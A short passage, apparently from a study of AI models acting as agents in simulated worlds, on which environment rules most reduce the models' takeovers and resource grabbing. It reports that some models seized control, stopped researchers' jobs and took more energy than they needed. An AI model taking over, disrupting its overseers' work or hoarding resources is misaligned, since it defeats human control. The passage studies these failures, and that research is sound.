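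The physics had the most reliable effects when it determined what an action could achieve. No candidate promised tasks in the figurehead worlds, where leaders had none to give, and nobody died of hunger once energy was symbolic. If agents sharing the budget could stop only their own researchers' jobs, takeovers would fall to zero for every model. Making energy more plentiful is a less certain remedy because it works only on models that take less when they need less, and several of these models didn't.
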